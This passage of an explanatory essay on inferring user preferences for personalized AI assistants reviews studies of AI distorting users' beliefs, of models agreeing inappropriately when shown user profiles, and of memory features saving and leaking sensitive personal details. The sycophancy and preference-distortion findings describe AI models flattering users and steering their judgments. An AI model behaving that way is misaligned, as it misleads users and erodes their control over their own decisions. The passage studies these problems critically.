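Every method so far treats a preference as whatever best explains a person's choices, but people sometimes regret their choices. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant could distort users' beliefs, make their value judgments for them or take over decisions that should reflect their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written, and said things like "it wasn't me".

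In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average. An inference network trained on these ratings would infer that the users wanted more such conversations, and more data would only strengthen that inference. Sharma and colleagues caution that the ratings could also reflect a genuine wish to defer.

An assistant can't rely only on asking people what they want. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help, but urgency had almost no relation to when they chose it. The best predictor was the effort a task required. This doesn't make their choices a better guide than their stated reasons to what they would endorse. An assistant could compare a user's stated reasons with their choices and ask about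 any conflict, or ask some weeks later whether they were glad of its help.

This problem comes from the data and the definition of a preference. It would remain even if a company ran an exact calculation for each user.

### Flattery

People may choose a reply that doesn't leave them better off, most clearly when the reply agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated an objective AI as less respectful than an ordinary or a flattering one.

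Models are more likely to agree with a user inappropriately when they know about that user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models messages from invented users that invited agreement where the model should have objected or added a qualification. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The rate rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. These were stress tests, so they don't measure how often flattery occurs in ordinary use.

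Bhattacharjee and colleagues found weaker evidence that training on human votes makes models flatter users. In one large dataset, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, collected in five countries to study diverse values, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement appeared when the user was right, but a reward model could still learn from such data to reward agreement in general.

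The profiles in this experiment were plain text and weren't inferred by a network, so flattery doesn't require amortized inference. A user vector could have the same effect less visibly, if one of its numbers came to stand for "likes to hear that they are right". *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) points out that a model can adapt to someone without mirroring their views. A developer could let the posterior set an answer's length, format and difficulty, but not let it affect whether the model judges a claim to be true.

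### The privacy of an inferred profile

Assistants already keep notes that users didn't ask for. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory, donated by 80 users. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without an explicit request from the user. Using GPT-4o to label the entries, the researchers found personal data as defined by European law in 28% and psychological information, such as a fear of failure, in 52%. About a third of the users had health information in memory, although OpenAI's stated policy is not to save sensitive facts unless the user asks.

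Most of these entries restated what users had said, but a model can also infer things they didn't say. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. From that alone, a model can guess at her job, her relationship with her manager and her health.

Such guesses can reach other people through the assistant's replies. *InferPriv* (2026) tested personalized models on routine messages and had a recipient guess the user's sensitive attributes. Even with one guess per reply, the recipient correctly inferred attributes 17 percentage points more often, on average, than the replies stated them outright. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced the leaks but didn't stop them. Hiding the profile doesn't fully protect it, since *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) recovered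 hidden information about users by observing how an agent behaved. Stronger defences made the agent less useful to its user.

Any personalized assistant has these risks, including one that only stores old conversations. Amortization removes most of the per-person computation that used to limit profiling, and anyone who obtains the trained network can apply it to the records of people who never used the assistant. Deletion also becomes harder. If a user erases a saved conversation, a vector inferred from it remains until the company recomputes it, and a network trained on that conversation may retain traces even then.
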